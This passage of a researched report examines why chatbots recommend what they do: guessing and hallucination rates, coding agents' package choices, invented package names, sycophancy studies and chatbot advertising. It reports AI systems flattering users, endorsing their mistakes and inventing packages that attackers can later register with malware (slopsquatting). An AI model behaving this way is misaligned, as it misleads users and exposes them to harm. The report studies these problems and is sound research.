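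Another objection is that a benchmark does not train a model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the point about scoring but distinguishes the rewards used in training from the scores that help developers decide which model to release. New scoring rules would affect that decision, but they would affect training only where a benchmark doubles as training data. A company could therefore adopt the rules and still reward guesses during training.

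The same paper notes that the incentive to guess is clearest in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 attempts. A blind guess at the title of Allende's next novel is almost never right, so inventing *Tidewater* would have earned almost nothing on any test. The scoring argument can explain the invention only if models carry over a habit of guessing from questions where guesses sometimes earn points. That is plausible, but neither the theorem nor the SimpleQA comparison demonstrates it.

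Kalai and colleagues point out that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a benchmark still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Users can create similar pressure by asking for a fixed number of items. A request for exactly 15 new novels, like Niimi's prompt for exactly five papers per topic, does not allow for a shorter list. Asking for "up to 15, leaving out any you are unsure of" at least does.

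The evidence on such instructions is mixed. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested models on 50 questions with a prompt telling them to abstain when evidence was lacking. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, while the older GPT-3.5 still did so 6% of the time. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

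### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its rate is 50%, although only 20% of its responses were false.

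The next table lists rates the company published in October and November 2026. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

All the developers face largely the same public benchmarks, so benchmark scoring alone cannot explain a gap between 59% and 4%. The developers must also differ in their training methods or in how much they value a cautious answer. The settings may matter too, since the results page gives 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, while the table gives 11% at high effort. However, the company also removed some of the easier questions in October, which may explain part of that difference.

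A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that the net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Fable must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% that it did not get right. Its lead comes from answering more questions correctly rather than from declining to answer more often. The scoring also rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong.

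Companies' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The same revision lowered the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The gap between hallucination rates of 2% and 59% mostly indicates that the tests differ in their questions or in what they divide by.

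AA-Omniscience tests facts, not recommendations. Each of its questions has a correct answer, whereas a model can always answer a request for a summer novel with a real book. A model that rarely guesses at legal facts may still invent a novel to complete a list. Researchers could measure this by asking for 15 books when a library catalogue contains only six that meet the conditions, then counting how often the model stops at six, adds famous books that do not fit, or invents the other nine.

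## Software packages: the default choice and the invented name

Programmers build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse (many are also called libraries). A public registry stores packages under unique names, and one command installs any of them. PyPI, the Python registry, has about 857,000 names, and npm, the JavaScript registry, has about 4.2 million. Researchers can read a coding assistant's choice of package directly from the code it writes, and software can check the registry to see whether that package exists.

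### Familiar libraries and languages

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, all since superseded, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it.

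A reference solution is only one good answer, so some of those 192 choices may have been sensible. The paper's comparison of old and new libraries is weaker evidence of bias. When the models started a web server project, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used the newer FastAPI. The researchers treat FastAPI as overlooked because it was gaining stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) faster, but fast-growing popularity does not make a library a better fit.

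The results for programming languages are more convincing. The researchers described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react quickly, and collected 100 responses per project from each model. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

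When the researchers asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the models' top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain most of the preference for Python, just as it could not explain why the models in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment contradicted their own figures. However, the researchers recorded only which language each response used, so the study does not show that the Python versions would have been too slow.

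Models may prefer Python partly because they saw so much of it in training. But Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers also gave it extra weight when selecting training data or during later training.

### What coding agents install

A coding agent edits a project's files and runs commands, so its choice of software may go into the program without anyone comparing the alternatives. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Anthropic's agent with three models on four small projects, using open-ended requests such as "add user authentication". They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of 2,430 responses. The agent chose Stripe for payments in 64 of 70 cases and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release in 152 of 162.

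These are generic picks, but not always the most established ones. Redux, a long-standing library for managing data in web applications, was never the main choice in 88 responses, while the newer Zustand was chosen 57 times. The default also changed between models. For database access in one JavaScript project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the newer Drizzle. Each model answered that question at most 15 times, so the percentages are rough, but a switch this large is unlikely to be chance.

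In 12% of the identifiable cases, the agent wrote its own code instead of choosing an existing tool. For feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on for some users, it did so in 69% of cases. Writing new code avoids both famous and invented packages, but the programmer has to maintain it.

Other agents have different defaults. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a study in which Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor were given identical tasks and all chose the same product for only 42% of them. PayPal came up in 139 sessions, but no agent chose it. Armature, the company behind the study, sells services that help products get chosen by coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter.

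*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a future experiment, rejects equal shares as a baseline for judging such results because the candidate libraries are rarely equally suitable. The experiment will instead test whether one library is chosen more than half the time and whether the same library is chosen most often across agents and languages.

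Agents seem to use a wider range of libraries in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five agents proposed to 1,832 projects on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, which the researchers contrast with the narrow range in the earlier tests. But much of this variety may come from the projects, because an agent often has to work with the libraries its project already uses. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new package to a project's list of requirements. Those changes added 1,119 different packages, though much of that variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects.

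### Trying to widen the choice

Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, tried to get small Llama models to recommend less common Java libraries. They gave the model a description of a project and some of the libraries it used, then compared the model's suggestions with other libraries the project used. Most of the prompts that included worked examples also told the model to avoid popular libraries.

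In the table, precision is the share of suggestions that matched the project's real libraries, and coverage is the share of the catalogue that the model suggested at least once. The last column is a score that rises when the correct suggestions are less popular.

| Model and method | Precision | Coverage | Score for less popular correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain prompt | 12% | 26% | 15% |
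| Llama 2 13B, examples in the prompt | 17% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B, examples and earlier conversation | 24% | 34% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples | 47% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples and popularity penalty | 67% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B, examples, penalty and fine-tuning | 45% | 55% | 60% |

Adding the earlier conversation helped a little, but switching to a newer model helped much more. The popularity penalty raised precision but appears to have had the opposite of its intended effect, since coverage fell and the correct suggestions became more popular.

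The formula may explain why. It gives each library a score of 1/(*r* + 1), where *r* is its "popularity rank", and a higher score makes a recommendation more likely. If *r* counts how often projects use a library, one with 9 uses scores 0.1 and one with 999 uses scores 0.001, as intended. But if *r* is an ordinary ranking that starts at 1, the most popular library scores 0.5 and the hundredth about 0.01, which rewards popularity. The paper describes *r* as usage, but the results look more like what an ordinary ranking would produce.

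Fine-tuning the model as well made its correct suggestions the least popular, but precision and coverage were slightly lower than with examples alone. Di Sipio and colleagues did not test fine-tuning without the penalty, so the separate effect of fine-tuning is unclear. Even the best version found a fifth of the libraries it should have found, and they conclude that these models cannot yet solve the problem.

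Asking for obscure packages may also lead to mistakes in their names. The paper's sample output includes Javalin, a real Java web framework, but lists it under the wrong publisher. The real package is io.javalin:javalin, so installing the suggested one should fail.

### Names that are not in the registry

The best-known study of invented packages is *We Have a Package for You!* by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, first posted in 2024. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these names were each produced by only one model.

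In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The models answered without searching the web or running their code. None is now its developer's best model.

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
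| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

None of these models did better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study, which scored 3.59%. But the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now performed about as well as the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini ranks last in the first column and first in the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

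Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python packages across eight models. One Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half the packages it named. Always choosing the most likely next token reduced the average to 19.3%, and retrieval reduced it to 11.5%. A method that changed how the software scored each token raised it to 32.3%.

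Invented names also recur. In Churilov's test, the models invented 2,282 different names, and all five models invented 104 of them. These 104 were fewer than 5% of the invented names but made up 42% of the times the models mentioned one. More than half of the 104 differed from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same informal names from tutorials or apply naming conventions too broadly.

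*WildCode Revisited* (2025) suggests instead that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. Given prompts from real users, the models invented 21 JavaScript package names, each of which appeared only once. But their answers contained only 325 different JavaScript packages in all, and such a small sample would miss many repetitions. Churilov, by comparison, collected nearly 200,000 responses.

### The risk from repeated names

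An invented name is usually harmless at first, because the installation fails. But someone may later publish harmful code under that name. The installation then succeeds, and the code can run on the programmer's computer. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. A name that several models repeat is a greater risk because it can reach more people.

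So far, people seem to register few of the invented names. Within about six months, they had registered 25 of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study. At least one of these packages contained malware, one was an empty placeholder, and Churilov did not inspect most of the others. Researchers and defenders also register such names to stop attackers from using them. The models suggested at least 23 further names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

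Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for most of that time, so he could test whether publication encouraged registrations. About 1% of names were registered in both groups (1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others). The groups were too small to detect a modest effect.

### What a registry check can establish

Software can look up every suggested package before installing it, or while the model is still writing, as *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes. This catches an invented name only until somebody registers it. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small models invented already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages published to occupy the name, so a simple lookup would have accepted them. The paper therefore adds a second check and has the model try again when a name fails. With another model as a fallback, the system produced code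 without invented packages for 76% of 300 prompts, many designed to provoke mistakes.

A lookup can also reject correct code, because Python programs may import a package under a name that differs from its registry name. For example, programs import PyYAML as "yaml". Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such names as inventions and reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Correcting this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

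A package that exists today may not have existed when the model named it, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the response. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) is stricter and counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it.

Even a perfect check that a package exists and is safe would not show that it suits the task. NumPy, for example, would pass any registry check even if the program had no use for it. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists other questions that programmers must answer, such as whether they need an external package, whether one already in the project would do, and which version to use.

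### The case for conventional choices

These limits are one reason to prefer well-known packages. A library that thousands of projects have used for years is unlikely to be a recently uploaded malicious package, and the models rarely get its name wrong. *WildCode Revisited* found no invented names among those that each appeared in hundreds of pieces of code. Established libraries also tend to have better documentation and more people fixing bugs, and other programmers are more likely to know them.

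A coding assistant may also write better code with familiar tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages, using an automatic judge to check the solutions. The models succeeded significantly more often in mainstream languages than in niche ones such as Erlang and Racket, where much of their code did not compile. A language that suits a project better in principle can therefore be a worse choice for someone who relies on the assistant to write the program.

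This defence works well when a request leaves the choice open. In Twist and colleagues' tests, all eight models used the same two popular libraries, Requests and Beautiful Soup, every time they wrote a program to collect data from web pages. The task required nothing unusual, so their agreement is no more a fault than naming DeWalt when someone asks for a cordless drill. The defence is much weaker for the trading platform, because speed was a stated requirement.

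Over time, popular tools can also gain from the same kind of feedback loop as popular films. Gu and colleagues consider such a loop likely but cannot separate its effect from the advantages that popular languages already had.

Programmers can avoid an unsuitable default by asking the assistant to compare languages or libraries first, then naming the best one when they ask for the code. This could change the result, since the models often used something different from what they recommended. If the better choice is a niche language, though, the code will need more testing.

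## Advice that follows the user's own opinion

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score (the reward) for each and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this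 an early assessment and did not report the effect of removing each change separately.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, which was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people often like being agreed with.

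### How much raters reward agreement

Researchers had suspected for some time that human ratings encourage sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, all now obsolete, for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics. The feedback shifted towards the user's stated opinion of the text. They also analysed about 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. An answer that matched the user's beliefs was about 6% more likely to be preferred, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025).

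In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since examined three larger collections of human ratings. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user, then compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected.

| Source of ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
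|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters therefore had only a mild preference for agreement, and some of it was justified because the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether ratings reward flattery seems to depend on the raters and their instructions. The researchers did not train models on these ratings, so they could not measure how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

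Training without human raters can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness, and another model used them to score a small Llama model's answers during training. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. The researchers then measured how often the trained model agreed when the situation called for correction or doubt. Across 20 values picked as likely to increase such agreement, the rate averaged 39.9% with instructions that favoured the values and 36.9% with instructions that favoured their opposites. For 20 randomly chosen values, the results shifted in both directions.

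### Agreement before preference tuning

If ratings were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply during preference tuning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for such a rise in three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). At each stage of training, they tested whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, sided with users' stated opinions or validated people who asked for personal advice.

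Most of the sycophancy was already present after training on example answers, before preference tuning. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score at that stage was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came from OLMo 3's final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that software can check. In that round, the share of answers siding with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

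Even the base models chose the user's opinion over another about 72% of the time. They also switched away from correct answers more often than the finished models did. A base model may do this because it continues text in the same direction.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's account. OpenAI added users' live ratings to the training of a widely used product, whereas the three open models learned from fixed datasets. Ratings can worsen a tendency that they did not cause. They may also contribute indirectly, because some of OpenAI's example answers come from existing models. If those models are already sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy from their answers before its own preference tuning begins.

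### Sycophantic advice that brings choices together

A chatbot that supports whatever people already think might push them further in that direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 decision tasks, including investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant completed ten tasks and began each one by saying which way they were leaning, such as towards giving the stranger a little or a lot.

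Participants then made their decision in one of three randomly assigned conditions: alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the suggested opening message stated the participant's leaning.

To measure agreement, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the options in the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 marked which of these the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations, and rated how much the chatbot agreed with and flattered the participant. These ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning.

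The last column of the table shows the difference between the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. The unit is the standard deviation of decisions made without a chatbot.

| Condition | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

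The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported the user. Making it more sycophantic removed nearly all of this effect but did not widen the gap compared with using no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

Both findings can hold because slanted advice may still be less extreme than the user's own view. Suppose the correct forecast is 50, Ana's own forecast is 30 and Ben's is 70. A chatbot that shifts its estimate 10 points towards the user gives Ana an estimate of 40 and Ben one of 60. Each then moves halfway towards what they take to be the chatbot's real estimate. If they believe the number they were given, they end up at 35 and 65, and the gap between them falls from 40 to 30. If they expect the slant and correct for it, they work out that the real estimate is 50 and end up at 40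 and 60.

If the slant doubles, the chatbot repeats 30 to Ana and 70 to Ben. Users who believe it do not change their opinions. Users who still correct for a slant of only 10 end up at 35 and 65, so the advice helps them less than before.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people do make such corrections. As support, they found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, but they did not observe the corrections directly. There is better evidence that the chatbot supplied useful information. Participants became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts.

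Convergence is less clearly an improvement in matters of taste. If two readers want different kinds of novel, advice that brings their choices together may just give both a generic pick. In one task, people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. This was the only task where the gap widened by a close to significant amount (*p* = 0.054), but one or two results that strong would be unsurprising among 30 tasks, and the task didn't involve choosing between products.

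Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found clearer harm when 800 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. People who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the advice was worse than no advice.

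Those participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers more highly, whereas people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful. This may be because Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with users to one that didn't, while Conlon and Schwardmann started with a chatbot that already agreed a lot and made it agree more.

### Stored memories and past conversations

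A chatbot with memory can also respond to opinions that the user expressed weeks earlier. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who made about 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

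| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A memory profile is a short summary of what the chatbot has learned about someone. In three models it had a much larger effect than the full history, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Llama 4 Scout also became more agreeable after conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so context can make a model more agreeable even when it contains no opinion to follow.

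Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented people to test whether a profile had to belong to the person asking to affect a model's answer. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while someone else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was smaller when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question.

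Memory software can make this worse by supplying irrelevant details. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems and found that they retrieved stored details even for unrelated questions. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' factual errors fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it. The researchers wrote the questions to invite agreement, so these scores probably overstate the problem in ordinary use.

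### When the model is unsure

Some apparent sycophancy may be uncertainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions up to 100 times each. They used entropy to measure how much the answers varied, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each option's share of the answers. Entropy is zero if a model always gives the same answer and one bit if it splits its answers evenly between two options. They then suggested a wrong option and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

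A model switched its answer in 10% to 29% of cases on average, depending on the subject, on questions where its answer had never varied, compared with 30% to 40% on the other questions. Uncertainty therefore explains some of the yielding, but models also gave up answers they had chosen every time.

A chatbot may often have little basis for choosing among several suitable novels, so a reader's remark about Alison Moore's *The Lighthouse* could easily determine which one it recommends. If so, giving the chatbot plot summaries might help more than training it to resist pressure.

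A user's opinion can also contain evidence. As *BASIL* (2025) points out, a model that changes its answer after hearing from the user may be updating rationally. For example, if a shopper says a kettle leaked after a month, the chatbot has a good reason to suggest a different one.

### Respecting a preference or endorsing a mistake

Hallak and colleagues define good product advice as a recommendation that meets the user's firm requirements, rests on accurate facts and strikes a defensible balance among their preferences. This definition helps distinguish sycophancy from ordinary service. Someone who needs six seats for at most $20,000 and likes minivans should get a minivan, even if the chatbot would otherwise have picked an SUV. But if the same person's favourite car has only five seats, recommending it without comment is a mistake.

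The same test applies to a reader who thinks *The Lighthouse* is about lighthouse keepers. The chatbot should correct the mistake, but if the reader replies, "I know, but I'd like to read it anyway", the request has changed and the book is now a good recommendation.

### A missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested the simplest case, in which a user names a favourite product, book or place before asking for a recommendation. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested a similar case in *Reading Too Much into Context*. They asked five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so each of the 24 tasks had one correct answer. Before some of the tasks, they gave the models a review about something irrelevant to the choice, such as packaging.

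Reviews that praised the wrong product raised its chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points, and reviews that criticised it raised the chance by 17. Naming the product therefore had far more effect than the opinion expressed. A chatbot that recommends a user's favourite may be responding to the product's name rather than to the user's opinion.

Hallak and colleagues also showed six models their own car recommendation next to one from a Reddit forum, without revealing where either came from. The models preferred the forum's car, whichever came first, in only 1.9% to 6.5% of the comparisons. With these rates as a baseline, a similar comparison could test whether models switch more often when the user says the other car is their favourite.

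A full experiment would vary only what the user says about one item. The percentages in this example are invented.

| What the reader says about *The Lighthouse* | How often the chatbot recommends it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| "I've come across this novel." | 20% |
| "My neighbour thinks it's the best one." | 24% |
| "I think it's the best one." | 45% |

Here, mentioning the book adds 15 points and the reader's own enthusiasm adds 25 more. The neighbour's enthusiasm adds only 4, so most of the effect comes from whose opinion it is. The researchers would also have to ask the model separately whether the book is about keepers, to rule out ignorance. They would need to repeat each request with memory switched off as well.

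Some of the named favourites should fit the request as well as the alternatives do, because following the user is reasonable in those cases. The favourites should also include both famous and obscure items, because sycophancy would make a chatbot more likely to recommend an obscure book that the user had named, whereas popularity bias would work against it.

### Famous picks for users who stated no view

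Even a large effect in this experiment would not explain why chatbots recommend famous items to people who express no opinion. When Chu and Hou listed ten skincare products with identical specifications, the models always chose the known brand, although the buyer had expressed no view about any of them. Rienecker and colleagues found that three models named their top-ranked brand or other item in 70% to 76% of responses, and this preference persisted across different kinds of user and wordings.

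Typicality bias and the names a model learned in pretraining can explain a famous pick without any cue from the user. If guessing what most people would like to hear counted as sycophancy, almost any popular recommendation would be sycophantic, and the term would no longer identify a separate cause. A stored profile might still contain a cue that the user has forgotten, and repeating the request with memory off could reveal it.

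### Neutral wording and other remedies

The easiest remedy is to ask for a recommendation before giving an opinion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third, and more when users gave their view at the start than when they objected afterwards. "Is this novel about a lighthouse keeper?" is therefore safer than "I think this is the best novel about lighthouse keepers, don't you?" But Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that even a neutral mention of a book could lead the model to favour it, so it is better to leave the title out of the first request.

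Models often give in when a user challenges them in conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) contrasts this setting with asking a model to evaluate answers. Someone comparing a favourite with other items could therefore list them all without saying which is the favourite, then repeat the question with the items in a different order.

Inviting disagreement may also help. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% when users seemed closed to other views and 14% when they seemed open. The messages differed in other ways, and the grading took the user's openness into account, so adding "tell me if I'm wrong" may have a smaller effect.

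General instructions to be objective are less effective. When Zheng and colleagues showed models opposing opinions from Reddit, a reminder to stay objective reduced the difference between the resulting choices by only 15% to 20%. In another experiment, an instruction to think critically reduced the influence of bad experiences by 37% but did not reduce the influence of good ones.

The memory-filtering methods that Hu and colleagues tested also gave limited relief and often made useful personalisation worse. Models without memory still did best. For a single recommendation, a user can switch memory off and state the relevant preferences in the request.

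Developers can intervene earlier. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing human ratings so that they do not reward agreement with mistaken claims. Yang and colleagues would start with the pretraining text and example answers. Neither team has trained a model to test its proposal.

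## Sponsored products and chatbots that recommend themselves

A chatbot can also favour a product because a seller pays to promote it, or because the chatbot's developer makes it. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with American adults who used the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a figure of 20,000 advertisers for late August.

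### Ads below the answer

ChatGPT's ads normally appear below the answer, with a label. Someone who asks about recipes might see one for a meal kit. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that the ads run on systems separate from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape or rank its responses. By default, the model cannot see the ads.

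The ad system does use the conversation, however. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings to find matching ads, and a separately trained language model suggests candidates. OpenAI then ranks the ads by factors that include relevance and the advertisers' bids. An ad can therefore match an answer closely without having influenced it. In a test described by Search Engine Land, ads followed about one in five questions on the free tier, and a question that named a brand sometimes brought up an ad for a direct rival.

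Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects their official descriptions as of May 2026, which the table summarises.

| Service | Company's description |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining why they are relevant |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the overview and, in some markets, within it |
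| Meta AI | Shopping suggestions; Meta may use conversations to personalise ads on its other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings in which advertisers cannot buy a place |
| Claude | No ads and no influence from advertisers |

There is little outside evidence about these promises. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of live chatbot ads, which found that ChatGPT showed them below the answer and separate from its text. That supports OpenAI's description of where the ads appear, but it doesn't show whether the answers are independent of the ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees the ads, which doesn't settle that question either.

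Users seem to prefer labelled ads near the end of a response. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared copies of the same answer with the same ad in different positions. Labelling the ad as sponsored shifted their preference towards later positions. They also tended to like an answer less when its ad was easier to notice, so advertisers have a reason to want positions that users dislike.

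### Payment that changes the answer

A seller's money would have a different effect if it changed the recommendation itself. The simplest method is to add a line to the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model before the user's message. The user normally doesn't see this text.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a change from what the model would have produced without the intervention. In simplified notation, for a product *x*, a user *u* and a context *c*, the influence is

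*P*(*x* | intervention, *u*, *c*) − *P*(*x* | no intervention, *u*, *c*)

Suppose a chatbot recommends *The Light Between Oceans* in 60% of answers about lighthouse novels. A publisher then pays the chatbot's operator to promote the novel, and the share rises to 75%. The payment raised the share by 15 percentage points, but no single answer looks suspicious because the novel was already the usual pick.

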